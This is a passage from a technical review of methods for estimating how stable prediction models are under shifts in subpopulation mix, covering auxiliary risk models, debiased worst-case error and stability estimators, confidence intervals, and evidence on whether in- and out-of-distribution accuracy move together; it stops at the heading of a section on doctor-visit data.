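Two prediction models with identical conditional risks can receive different stability estimates. If the auxiliary model recovers the full spread of risks for one and half the spread for the other, the estimates at a threshold of 30% are 0.51 and 1.76 respectively, so the model whose errors are harder to predict looks more robust.

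Vasilyev and colleagues' results show that an auxiliary model can predict some models' losses much better than others'. On one dataset, a random forest predicted the losses of a linear regression with an absolute error equal to 29% of the average loss, compared with 97% for the losses of another random forest. The linear model's mistakes follow a pattern that a forest can fit. The evaluated forest's remaining mistakes may be noise, in which case its risk really is even. They may also follow a pattern that the second forest also fails to fit, in which case the evaluated forest's stability is overstated. The same uncertainty applies to Namkoong and colleagues' results, because they used a forest to judge all their models, one of which was itself a forest.

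Using the same Z, the same splits and the same tuning rule for every prediction model removes some of the unevenness. The tuned settings should be allowed to differ, because the best leaf size for one model's losses may be wrong for another's.

### Checking the auxiliary model

The first check compares the squared error of h on held-out cases with that of a constant prediction. If h does no better, any variation in it is probably noise. The size of the improvement is also informative, because it equals the variance of h when h is correct on average at each level of predicted risk. For the exact auxiliary model of model C, both are 0.0144. Adding 10 points of noise to h raises the variance to 0.0244 and lowers the improvement to 0.0044. Halving the spread of h instead lowers the variance to 0.0036 and the improvement to 0.0108.

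Gollakota and colleagues propose a stricter baseline, the loss implied by f's own probabilities. If f gives an outcome probability p, the implied expected squared loss is p(1 − p). They prove that an auxiliary model can beat this baseline only if f's probabilities are systematically wrong for some identifiable group. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the same criterion to 0-1 loss. An auxiliary model that fails to beat the baseline isn't necessarily bad, since f's probabilities may be good. When Z is only part of X, the fair comparison is with the implied loss averaged over cases with the same Z.

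A second check is to sort the held-out cases by h(Z), divide them into about ten bins, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the average actual loss. If the auxiliary model has halved the spread in risk, cases with a predicted risk of 32% will have an actual error rate of 50%. If it has fitted noise, cases with predicted risks of 40% and 60% will both have an actual error rate of 50%.

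An auxiliary model can pass this check even if it merges groups with different risks. The one that merges model C's bad group with other people predicts a 30% error rate for the merged group, which is correct. A constant prediction can also pass. By the Jensen argument, an h that is correct at every level of predicted risk can overstate stability but never understate it, apart from sampling error. The estimate is then best read as an upper limit on stability.

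To check for merged groups, the analyst can fit a second kind of auxiliary model, such as gradient-boosted trees alongside a forest. If both pass the calibration check but one gives a much lower stability, the lower figure is more trustworthy, because the other model has probably merged groups that differ.

Finally, the analyst can repeat the whole procedure with new random splits. If the ranking of two prediction models changes from split to split, the data are insufficient to rank them. Li and colleagues average their results over 50 random seeds and draw 95% intervals for the average. These intervals narrow with more seeds even though the dataset stays the same, so they do not include the uncertainty from sampling the dataset. Averaging also does not remove oversmoothing, which biases every split in the same direction.

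## From the auxiliary model to an estimate with an error bar

An error bar should show how much a result would change if the analyst had drawn a different sample of cases. When the result comes from an auxiliary model h, a new sample changes both the values of Z that the analyst averages over and the losses used to estimate the risk at each value. The existing theory for stability accounts for only the first change. For worst-case subpopulation error, Li and colleagues have a method that accounts for both, and a similar correction works for stability.

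### The plug-in estimate of stability

The plug-in estimate puts h in place of the conditional risk R:

Î = max over λ of { λy − log[ (1/n) Σ exp(λh(zᵢ)) ] }.

Namkoong and colleagues study this estimate for the case where the analyst observes the risks R₁, …, Rₙ directly. That is true in their queueing experiment, where each simulated run produces a cost. They derive the minimax rate, which is how fast the error of the best possible estimator shrinks on the least favourable distribution in a given class. For costs with a long tail like that of a gamma distribution, the rate is, up to logarithmic factors,

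n^−min(1/2, α/(σy)).

- n is the number of observations and y is the threshold.
- σ describes how quickly the tail thins. The chance of a cost above t falls roughly like exp(−σt), so E[exp(λR)] is infinite once λ reaches σ.
- α is a tail parameter between 0 and 1, unrelated to the share α in W_α. It limits how strongly the worst shift can tilt the distribution: λ* ≤ σ − α/y.

The rate changes at σy = 2α because the estimate depends on an average of exp(λ*R). An average converges at the usual rate, n^−1/2, if its terms have finite variance, which here requires 2λ* < σ. With λ* at its limit of σ − α/y, this becomes σy < 2α. At higher thresholds, a few extreme costs dominate the average. If σ = 1, α = 0.9 and y = 3.6, the error shrinks as n^−1/4, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four.

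The estimate also converges more slowly when the tails are thinner, because costs near a given threshold become rarer. Namkoong and colleagues prove that the plug-in estimate attains the minimax rate, so no other method avoids the slowdown. If the class also includes distributions with slightly different values of σ, no estimator's expected error can shrink faster than 1/log n.

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so they have no long tail, and the ordinary n^−1/2 rate applies. The constant multiplying that rate still grows with λ*, which rises without limit as y approaches the highest conditional risk. Near that point, a small error in h can change the estimate greatly. Model C has an error rate of 50% in a tenth of the population and 10% elsewhere, and its stability at a threshold of 48% is 1.99. If h predicts 47% for that tenth instead of 50%, no reweighting can reach 48%, and the estimated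 stability is infinite. At a threshold of 30%, the same error in h only raises the estimate from 0.51 to 0.60.

This theory gives no error bar for a prediction model, because it treats R as observed. In the health survey, Namkoong and colleagues put a random forest's predictions into the formula as if they were the true risks. Gupta and Rothenhäusler do allow for a fitted h in their s-value, which is exp(−stability). They prove that the plug-in estimate converges to the truth if the largest error of h, over all values of Z, shrinks to zero, but they do not say how fast. The errors of flexible models such as forests usually shrink more slowly than n^−1/2, and the plug-in estimate can converge just as slowly.

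### The debiased estimate of worst-case error

Li and colleagues correct the plug-in estimate of W_α, the average conditional risk in the worst share α of the population. If h is wrong, the first-order effect on the estimate is the average error of h among the cases it places in the worst share. That average is easy to estimate because, although nobody observes R for a single case, the average loss in a group estimates the group's average R.

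Li and colleagues cross-fit h as described earlier, averaging the results from K folds. With L for the loss, the steps for each fold are:

1. On the other folds, find the cut-off η, the (1 − α)-quantile of h(Z). This needs only Z, so records without outcomes can help.
2. On the held-out fold, compute the plug-in estimate, min over t of { t + (1/α) · average of (h(Z) − t)₊ }.
3. On the same fold, add the correction, which is the average of (1/α) · 1[h(Z) ≥ η] · (L − h(Z)). The indicator 1[·] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

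Suppose h halves the spread of model C's risks, so that it predicts 32% for the bad group and 12% for everyone else. At α = 0.1 the worst share is the bad group, and the plug-in estimate is 0.32. The actual error rate in that group is 50%, so the correction is 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18. Adding this to the plug-in estimate gives a debiased estimate of 0.50, the true value.

When no cases are tied at the cut-off, the debiased estimate is essentially the average actual loss among the held-out cases that h ranks worst. The predicted levels cancel, so h affects the estimate only through its ranking. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can be too low but not too high, because the group that h picks out is one of the subpopulations over which W_α takes the maximum.

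Mistakes in the ranking have little effect on the estimate when h is accurate. If h is within a small distance ε of R everywhere, it can misplace only cases whose risk is within about 2ε of the cut-off. There are few such cases, and swapping one for another changes the average loss very little, so the resulting error is roughly proportional to ε². But if h merges the bad group with an equal number of other people and predicts 30% for all of them, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.30. In that case h is off by 20 points, and the square of that error is not negligible.

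Li and colleagues use the uncorrected plug-in estimate for the certificate α*, the smallest share at which W_α stays within the threshold. With the halved spread and a threshold of 30%, this gives 11% for model C instead of the true 20%, so the model appears to perform acceptably on much smaller groups than it does. An analyst can avoid this by searching for the share at which the debiased estimate crosses the threshold.

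### The confidence interval and what it requires

A 95% confidence interval for W_α is the estimate ± 1.96 · s/√n, where

s² = (1/α²) · Var[(h(Z) − η)₊] + Var[ (1/α) · 1[h(Z) ≥ η] · (L − h(Z)) ].

The first term reflects which values of Z were sampled, and the second reflects the noise in the losses. For yes-or-no losses, the second is usually much larger. Suppose the conditional risk is spread evenly between 0 and 40%. At α = 0.2, the cut-off is 32% and W_α is 36%. With 10,000 cases, the 95% interval is 36% ± 2.1 percentage points. Treating h as the true risk and keeping only the first term would give ± 0.2 points, which is about eleven times too narrow.

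Li and colleagues prove that the interval has the right coverage in large samples under three main conditions. The noise in the losses must have bounded variance. The conditional risk must have a positive density at the cut-off, which rules out ties there. The error in the cut-off and the largest error of h over all values of Z must both shrink faster than n^−1/3.

The last condition is weaker than the n^−1/2 that a plug-in estimate would generally need. For 8,000 cases, n^−1/3 is 0.05 and n^−1/2 is 0.011. The rough argument about misplaced cases suggests that even n^−1/4 might be enough; the published proof uses a looser limit on how many cases h misplaces. But the condition applies to the largest error anywhere, so a forest that pools a rare group of patients with healthier ones can violate it even if its average error is low. The analyst cannot check this directly.

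Subbaswamy and colleagues assume the same n^−1/3 rate and explain what happens if that assumption fails. If the components of the estimate converge too slowly, the estimate may still approach the true value, but its interval may be wrong. If h does not converge to R at all, the estimate does not converge to the true value.

A similar problem arises in the study of treatments. Each person either receives a treatment or does not, so nobody can observe its effect on one person. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) uses the average effect given covariates to bound the average effect among the worst-affected share of people, and gives confidence intervals for those bounds. In an application to a hypothetical change in French job-search counselling, a small average benefit came with harm to a substantial part of the population.

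### A guarantee for finite samples, and a simulation

The interval is valid only in the limit as the sample grows. The earlier three-term bound from Li and colleagues holds at any sample size, and it depends on Z only through how well h predicts the loss on new cases. Unlike the interval, it also allows ties and doesn't require h to converge at a particular rate. But the bound is too loose to replace the interval. For a loss between 0 and 1, with 10,000 cases, five folds, 95% probability and α = 0.2, the term that shrinks with the sample size is 2.6 times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

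The earlier simulation by Li and colleagues, in which a classifier fails on a rare group, provides little evidence of how well the interval works. They repeated the estimate 40 times at each sample size, but they describe the simulated estimator as the plug-in version and do not count how often a 95% interval contained the true value.

### The dispute over an earlier estimator

Subbaswamy and colleagues had proposed a similar estimator and called it debiased. In the case where no variables are held fixed, it is the average over held-out cases of

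η + (1/α) · (h(Z) − η)₊ + (1/α) · 1[h(Z) ≥ η] · (L − h(Z)).

The two methods differ only in how they set the cut-off. Li and colleagues choose the cut-off that minimizes the plug-in part on the held-out fold, while Subbaswamy and colleagues use one fitted on the other folds.

Li and colleagues object that the fitted cut-off is then a second source of error that needs its own correction, which the formula lacks. As far as they can tell, the estimator is not debiased and its proof is wrong. They point out, for example, that the proof relies on Danskin's theorem, a rule for differentiating a maximum or minimum, although the formula contains neither.

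Differentiating the formula shows whether the cut-off needs a correction. Put the true risk R in place of h. The last term then averages to zero whatever η is, because L averages R among cases with the same Z. The expected value is therefore

T(η) = η + (1/α) · E[(R(Z) − η)₊],

and its derivative is 1 − P(R(Z) ≥ η)/α. At the true (1 − α)-quantile, exactly a share α of cases lies above the cut-off, so the derivative is zero. This is the same first-order condition that makes the quantile the solution when the analyst minimizes over η. A small error in the cut-off therefore has no first-order effect, and needs no correction.

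In the earlier example, with risks spread evenly between 0 and 40%, a small error in the fitted cut-off has little effect on the result. If the cut-off is 30% instead of 32%, the formula gives 36.25% instead of 36%. If it is 31%, the formula gives 36.06%, so halving the error in the cut-off cuts the error in the result to a quarter.

The same reasoning works when h and the cut-off are both wrong. Let S be 1 for the cases that the estimator selects and S* be 1 for the true worst share. With a little algebra, the bias of the disputed formula is

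(1/α) · E[ (S − S*) · (R(Z) − η) ].

Only misplaced cases contribute to the bias, and for these R(Z) is close to η, so the bias is a product of two small quantities. The estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues is therefore debiased in the same sense as the later one, and the main criticism is mistaken. In large samples the two estimators also have the same variance, so they give the same interval.

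Some of the criticism of the proof is correct. Danskin's theorem does not apply to the formula, though the derivative is easy to compute without it. The proof also treats the selection of cases as moving smoothly from the true selection to the estimated one, but each case is either selected or not. This does not affect the derivative at the true values, because the selection there multiplies L − R(Z), which averages to zero.

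In practice, the choice between the two approaches matters little when only the distribution of Z may shift. Given the same h and cut-off, Li and colleagues' estimate is never higher than Subbaswamy and colleagues', because Li and colleagues minimize over the cut-off. When the analyst also holds some variables H fixed, the cut-off becomes a function of H, and only Subbaswamy and colleagues' approach is designed for that case.

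### A correction for stability

Spini uses the same debiasing idea to estimate the stability of a claim about a policy's effect. The estimator comes from the generalized method of moments, which chooses parameter values so that certain averages equal zero. It converges at the n^−1/2 rate even when the analyst uses a forest or a neural network to estimate how the effect varies. For a prediction model's loss, we can derive the correction directly in three steps.

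1. The plug-in estimate uses exp(λh) where it should use exp(λR). To first order, exp(λR) ≈ exp(λh) + λ·exp(λh)·(R − h).
2. Nobody observes R, but if the analyst fitted h on other cases, replacing R with L leaves the expected value unchanged.
3. So the analyst replaces exp(λh) with φ = exp(λh) · (1 + λ(L − h)), and the estimate becomes

Î = max over λ of { λy − log[ (1/n) Σ φᵢ ] }.

The remaining error in the average is about λ²·E[exp(λh)·(R − h)²]/2, which depends on the square of the error in h. Because there is no cut-off, ties cause no problems, and the typical error of h only needs to shrink faster than n^−1/4. However, λ grows as y approaches the highest conditional risk, so the factor λ² makes the correction unreliable there.

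The exponential function lies above its tangent, so any error in the corrected average makes it too low and the corrected stability too high. As with the debiased W_α, such an error makes a model look safer than it is.

The table applies the correction to model C at a threshold of 30%, where the true stability is 0.51. The values do not include sampling error. In the last column, the analyst first recalibrates h by replacing each prediction with the average loss among the cases that received it.

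| Auxiliary model | Plug-in | Corrected | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Halves the spread of the risks | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Adds or subtracts 10 points at random | 0.39 | no maximum | 0.51 |
| Merges the bad group with an equal number of others | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The correction removes about four fifths of the error when h halves the spread, but fails when h contains noise. Cases with a prediction of 60% then have an actual error rate of 50%, so the average of φ falls to zero as λ approaches 12, and the expression to maximize grows without limit. Holding λ at the plug-in value of 4.4 gives 0.60, hardly better than the uncorrected 0.39, because independent noise has no first-order effect for the correction to remove.

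Recalibrating h works in both cases. If h is right on average at every level of prediction, L − h averages to zero at each level, and so does the correction. The same is true of the correction to W_α. Both corrections fix errors that would show up when comparing predicted and actual losses, but neither can separate groups to which h gives the same prediction. A careful analyst will recalibrate h on cases outside the held-out fold, then apply the correction to remove the remaining error.

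The correction also provides an error bar. At the maximum, a small error in λ has no first-order effect, so the standard error is

(standard deviation of φᵢ) / (M·√n), where M is the average of φᵢ.

For model C with an exact h and 10,000 cases, the 95% interval is 0.51 ± 0.09. Treating h as the observed risk would give ± 0.03. With 500 cases, the size of the last part in the four-way split of the health survey, the interval is 0.51 ± 0.41, so wide that we can hardly distinguish a fragile model from a stable one.

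The interval is also unreliable when the threshold is very close to the test error. Stability is then near zero and depends on the square of the gap between the threshold and the test error, so the estimate is not normally distributed if that gap is no larger than the uncertainty in the test error.

### When Z takes only a few values

If Z consists of, say, age group and smoking status, many cases have the same predicted risk, and the cut-off for W_α may fall in the middle of a group of tied cases. The result can then depend on how the program treats ties. For model C at α = 0.2, the true value is 0.30. If h again halves the spread, the plug-in estimate is 0.22 and the cut-off is 12%, which is the prediction for everyone outside the bad group.

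A program that selects every case at or above the cut-off selects the whole population. The errors of h cancel over the whole population, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.22. If the program instead selects the bad group and a random ninth of the others, which together make up a fifth of the population, the correction is 0.08 and the estimate is 0.30.

Subbaswamy and colleagues break ties by adding a small random number, between 0 and ε, to each prediction. They prove that this changes the worst-case error by at most ε. In their sepsis study, where the only shifting variable was whether doctors had ordered a test, they set ε to 0.00001.

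Random noise does not help if the cut-off falls exactly between two groups. At α = 0.1, model C's worst share is exactly the bad group, and W_α is 50%. With an exact h, the plug-in part is still 50% if a sample contains more of the bad group than the population does, but it is lower if the sample contains less, because the program has to fill the share with other people. The errors are one-sided, so the normal interval does not apply. The simplest solution is to choose a slightly different share.

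If Z has only a few values, with hundreds of cases for each, the analyst can use the average loss in each group as h. Cross-fitting is still worthwhile, because an analyst who picks the worst group and measures its loss on the same cases will tend to choose groups that were merely unlucky, and the worst-case error will look too high.

### Intervals for the difference between two models

An analyst choosing between two models needs an error bar for the difference between their estimates. The analyst should evaluate both models on the same cases, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and this shared variation cancels in the difference. The error bar is easy to compute from the formulas above, since each estimate is, to first order, an average of one contribution per case.

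For W_α, the contribution of case i under a given model is

ψᵢ = η + (1/α) · (h(zᵢ) − η)₊ + (1/α) · 1[h(zᵢ) ≥ η] · (Lᵢ − h(zᵢ)),

with that model's own h, η and losses. The analyst subtracts one model's contribution from the other's for each case, and the standard error of the difference is the standard deviation of these n differences divided by √n. For stability, the contribution is −φᵢ/M, again with each model's own h and λ.

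The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the two sets of contributions are correlated. If each model has the evenly spread risks of the earlier example, with 10,000 cases and α = 0.2, the 95% interval for the difference is ± 3.0 points when the contributions are uncorrelated and ± 1.3 points when their correlation is 0.8. Pairing helps little when the two models fail on different people, because few cases belong to both of their worst shares.

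A comparison of two models may be inconclusive even with a large sample. Model D has no errors in half the population and a 28% error rate in the other half. At a threshold of 25%, its stability is 0.35 and model C's is 0.27. With 10,000 cases and an exact h for both, the interval for the difference is about ± 0.10 if the contributions are uncorrelated, so it includes zero. The analyst would need about 14,300 cases, or a correlation of at least 0.33, to conclude that D is more stable.

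Each interval is valid for a threshold or share that the analyst chose in advance. An analyst who plots both models' curves and then tests the point where they are farthest apart will find significant differences too often. The interval also does not account for merged groups. If h merges groups for one model and not for the other, the estimated difference can be precise and still have the wrong sign.

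## Why a model with lower test error can be less stable

When only the distribution of Z may shift, a model with higher test error can be much more stable than one with lower test error. If every variable may shift, though, the classifier with the lowest test error always tolerates the largest shift.

### When the ranking cannot change

As noted earlier, joint stability under 0-1 loss depends only on the test error p and the threshold y. It is the divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability y and one with probability p:

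y · log(y/p) + (1 − y) · log((1 − y)/(1 − p)).

Its derivative with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative whenever p is below y. So at any threshold the model currently meets, lower test error means higher joint stability.

The worst-case subpopulation error behaves the same way if the outcome may shift too. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) derives the formula min{1, p/α} for this error, where p is the test error and α is the subpopulation's share of the data. Models therefore rank by test error only until p reaches α. At α = 10%, models with test errors of 13.6% and 15.5% both score 100%, so the measure can't separate them.

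*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves the same for the worst-case error within a fixed divergence, for a family of divergences that includes KL. Choosing a model's settings by that criterion therefore gives the same settings as choosing them by test error. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends the result to many other measures, including the logarithm of the average of exp(λ · loss), which appears in the stability formula. The results hold because raising p can only change some losses from zero to one, so any measure that never falls when losses rise must put the models in the same order.

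Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to letting the shift give each case its own weight. They propose letting only the mix of a few categories change, such as the times and places at which the data were collected. All cases in a category then get the same weight, so the result depends on the category's average loss, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Conditioning on Z likewise replaces individual losses with their average at each value of Z.

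Z can even include every covariate, as long as the covariates don't determine the outcome. If they do, as when annotators can tell the correct label from a picture, R(X) is always 0 or 1 and the stability ranking again matches the ranking by test error.

When the loss can take more than two values, the model with lower test error can be less stable even if all covariates may shift. Suppose one dosing model is always wrong by 2 mg, while another is exact for 90% of patients and wrong by 10 mg for the rest. The second model has the lower average error, 1 mg. But its average rises to 3 mg if the share of patients it gets wrong grows to 30%, which is a shift with a divergence of 0.15, whereas no reweighting of the patients can raise the first model's average above 2 mg.

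### An example with three groups

Models E and F are classifiers, and Z divides the population into three groups.

| Group | Share today | R(Z), model E | R(Z), model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 70% | 8% | 13% |
| Medium | 20% | 15% | 17% |
| Small | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| **Test error** | | **13.6%** | **15.5%** |

Model E is better in the two groups that contain 90% of people, but much worse in the third. The calculation below uses a threshold of 25%.

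1. Find the λ at which the tilted population has an average error of 25%. It is 4.20 for E and 18.58 for F.
2. Multiply each group's share by exp(λR). For E this gives 0.98, 0.38 and 0.82, which add up to 2.17. For F it gives 7.8, 4.7 and 26.3, or 38.9 in all.
3. Subtract the logarithm of the sum from λy. The stability is 1.05 − 0.78 = 0.27 for E and 4.64 − 3.66 = 0.98 for F.

Dividing the numbers in step 2 by their sum gives the worst mix. The small group has to grow from 10% to 38% of the population before E's error rate reaches 25%, and to 68% before F's does. Joint stability necessarily ranks the models in the opposite order, at 0.046 for E and 0.030 for F.

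| Threshold | Stability, model E | Stability, model F |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.006 | 0 |
| 16% | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 16.8% | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 2.30 |
| 40% | finite | infinite |

The curves cross at a threshold of about 16.8%, where either model's worst mix has about 17.5% of people in the small group.

The worst-case subpopulation error W_α also reverses. For shares of 30% or more, the worst share contains the small and medium groups and part of the large one. Adding up the risks gives

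W_α = 0.08 + 0.056/α for model E, and W_α = 0.13 + 0.025/α for model F.

The two models have the same worst-case error, 17.0%, when 0.031/α = 0.05, which gives α = 0.62. A hospital that needs good performance in every subpopulation containing at least 80% of its patients would prefer E, whose worst-case error is 15.0%, compared with 16.1% for F. If it needs good performance in every subpopulation containing at least 20% of its patients, F is clearly better, at 23.5% compared with 32.5% for E.

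### What decides the order

When the threshold is close to the models' current test errors, mean error determines which model is more stable. At a threshold between the two test errors, such as 15%, F has no stability because its error already exceeds the threshold. A model with higher test error can therefore never be more stable at every threshold, and if it is more stable at any, the two stability curves must cross.

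A formula from Hu and colleagues shows how soon. If the chi-squared divergence of the shift is at most δ, and δ is not too large, the worst-case error is

m + √δ · s,

where m is the test error and s is the standard deviation of R(Z). For model E this is 13.6% + 12.4% · √δ, and for F it is 15.5% + 5.1% · √δ. E's lead of 1.9 points is gone when √δ reaches 1.9/7.4, or 0.26, and the error there is again 16.8%. The crossing point depends on the ratio of the lead in test error to the difference in spread, so a model with a tiny lead and a wider spread soon falls behind.

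For larger shifts, the highest values of R(Z) matter more than the standard deviation, as they did for models C and D. F's error rate can't exceed 30% under any mix of the three groups, while E's can reach 50%.

One measure can sometimes settle the comparison for the other. If a model has the lower W_α at every share, it is also at least as stable at every threshold. The proof reads the dual formula for W_α backwards:

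E[(R(Z) − η)₊] = max over α of { α · (W_α − η) }.

1. A lower W_α at every share therefore means a lower E[(R(Z) − η)₊] for every η, and a lower (or equal) mean.
2. For R ≥ 0, exp(λR) equals 1 + λR + λ² ∫ exp(λη) · (R − η)₊ dη, with the integral running from zero upwards. All its terms have positive weights, so E[exp(λR(Z))] is lower too.
3. The stability formula subtracts the logarithm of that average, so the stability is higher.

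The converse doesn't hold. Two models' W_α curves can cross even when their stability curves don't.

### What to conclude when the curves cross

When the model with the higher test error is more stable, there is always at least one population in which it has a lower error than the other model, even though stability is measured on a different worst population for each. For example, E's error reaches the 25% threshold in a mix at a divergence of 0.27. F's error stays below 25% in every population nearer than 0.98, so F does better in that mix, with an error of 20.1%.

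Whether that population matters depends on the hospital. If the two larger groups keep their present ratio, F makes fewer mistakes than E once the small group exceeds 17.8% of patients. Below that share, F makes more mistakes, with 1.9 more per hundred patients at today's mix and up to 4.3 more if the small group disappears. E is the better choice for a hospital that expects the small group to stay near a tenth of patients, even though F is more stable at 25%.

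Reporting stability at only one threshold would hide the fact that the more stable model depends on the threshold. E is more stable at 16% and F at 20%, and few hospitals can justify their limit to within four points. The full curves show whether the choice of model is sensitive to the limit. Sampling error also makes the crossing point uncertain, and an analyst who can't distinguish the two models' stabilities near the hospital's limit has little reason to choose the one with higher test error.

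If the limit isn't firm, the analyst can report both models and the crossing point, and leave the choice to someone who knows which changes are coming. The analyst can also try to find out why E fails in the small group, since a repaired E might be better everywhere.

### Accuracy on old and new data often moves together

A large body of evidence suggests such reversals are less common in practice than the example might imply. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models on pairs of old and new datasets, mostly of images. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new dataset against its accuracy on the old one, using axes that stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the models fell close to a straight line, usually well below the line where the two accuracies are equal.

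| Change in the data | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs to a similar new collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs to a similar new collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, to later years and the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, to new cameras (pretrained models) | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, to new cameras (models trained from scratch) | 63 | 0.536 |

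The satellite result is the most relevant to subpopulations, because its new accuracy is each model's accuracy in its worst region. Models with lower test error were reliably more accurate there too.

The same pattern appears in later studies and in tabular data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reports a linear trend between accuracy on the original and shifted data across 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes, also found that accuracy on the original images correlated with accuracy on the changed ones. Larger models did better on the changed images, but their higher accuracy on the original ones accounted for the improvement.

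A high R² across a wide range of models is weak evidence about how two similar models compare. Suppose new accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across the models. With an R² of 0.997, a model's new accuracy typically differs from the fitted line by about half a point. With an R² of 0.881, it differs by about 3.5 points, which is more than E's 1.9-point lead over F.

### Which sets of models keep their order

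If one model has lower conditional risk at every value of Z, it also has lower average loss under every mix of those values, so the two models' curves never cross. The ranking can reverse only if the model with more errors overall has fewer errors in at least one group, as it does in the small group above. Mania and Sra, whose work Miller and colleagues cite, explain the straight lines in a similar way, arguing that a model is rarely right on examples that a more accurate model gets wrong.

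Models that differ only in one setting are especially likely to keep their order. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, study linear regressions with a penalty that pulls the coefficients toward zero. In one of their cases, the true coefficients lie entirely in directions that vary in the training data. The penalty then just multiplies the true coefficients by some factor a between 0 and 1, and the squared error is

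(1 − a)² · c + noise

under both distributions, with different values of c and of the noise. Only (1 − a)² depends on the penalty, so improving the model on the old data can't make it worse on the new data. LeJeune and colleagues obtain a similar ordering for classification error in large problems, under stronger assumptions about the data and the shift.

This result doesn't extend to comparisons between types of model, because different types follow different curves. An analyst tuning a single regression can often rely on test error, but one choosing between boosted trees and a random forest has no such assurance and should compare the two models' estimated conditional risks across Z. If the same model has the lower risk throughout, apart from reversals that noise could explain, the curves won't cross.

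The relation also depends on how the shift arises. Miller and colleagues prove that it is nearly linear in a simple model with two bell-shaped classes, if the direction of the shift is random and independent of the classifiers. The deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of covariates. If an adversary who has seen the classifiers chooses the direction, the relation can be far from linear.

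Stability measures robustness to an adversarial shift, because the exponential tilt adds weight where the model performs poorly. Models can therefore keep their ranking under most ordinary shifts and still differ greatly in how small a shift could hurt them. Low stability is a reason to check whether the damaging shift is plausible, but it does not mean that the model will perform worse than the others.

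### Which shifts break the pattern

Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from the old hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital, where staining and imaging differ. Adding plain random noise to photographs lowered the R² to 0.44, but noise with the same correlations as the photographs gave an R² of 0.93.

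In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks on the tissue slides, using different random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better on the old hospitals did worse on the new one. This pattern disappeared when they pooled the networks and kept only the versions with ten passes. They found inverse relations to varying degrees in four of five further datasets, and argue that earlier studies missed them by comparing too narrow a selection of models. An analyst who uses test error to decide when to stop training can therefore choose a version that does worse on shifted data.

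When a model with lower test error is less stable, the usual cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps prediction in the old data but misleads in the new. If cows mostly appear on grass in the old data, a classifier can gain accuracy by recognizing grass, but it will lose accuracy when cows appear on beaches. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can also make the correlation between accuracy on old and new data negative.

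Changes in the mix of subpopulations, the kind of shift that stability concerns, often produce a curve instead of a line when accuracy after the shift is plotted against accuracy before it. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) compared accuracy on majority and minority subpopulations and found a crescent-shaped relation, which bent more when the training data contained a stronger spurious correlation. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that methods for predicting accuracy on new data fail when the subpopulations combine an attribute with the outcome category and the two have a strong spurious correlation. The methods worked much better on subpopulations without such a correlation. To capture this kind of shift, Z has to include the outcome category as well as the attribute, for example the animal as well as the background for cows on grass and cows on beaches. If Z contains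 only the background, the calculation holds fixed the relation between animal and background, even though the shift changes it.

Similarly, in the tabular results of Liu and colleagues given earlier, accuracy on the original data predicted accuracy on the new data well when the mix of covariates changed, but often poorly when the relationship between covariates and outcomes changed.

How often researchers find a linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy also depends on which shifts they test. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a dataset suited to detecting reliance on spurious correlations should not show a strong positive relation between the two. Most popular datasets do, so the pattern may reflect the choice of datasets more than how models behave in deployment.

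Models with higher accuracy on the old data can do worse on part of the new data, even when they do better on the new data as a whole. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for such subsets in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. They checked the subsets on models not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and nearly disappeared on the images that models most often misclassified, so the selected images weren't just the difficult ones.

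However, the search used the models' right and wrong answers on each image and could combine any images that produced a reversal. A real change in the patient mix does not select images this way. The chest X-ray subset did contain more patients with certain pleural conditions (68%, against 61% overall). A hospital could record these conditions and include them in Z. An analyst could then calculate how much of the reversal remains when only the share of those patients can change.

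## Comparisons of models on real data

An analyst who chooses models by stability or worst-case error needs evidence that those models do better when the data change. A single later dataset is not enough, because the measures describe the most damaging shift, and the real shift may not harm even a fragile model. But if fragile models did no worse than stable ones across many real shifts, there would be little reason to compute the measures. The main evidence comes from experiments with data on doctor visits, drug doses, satellite images and sepsis, all run by researchers who proposed or developed the measures.

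### Predicting doctor visits

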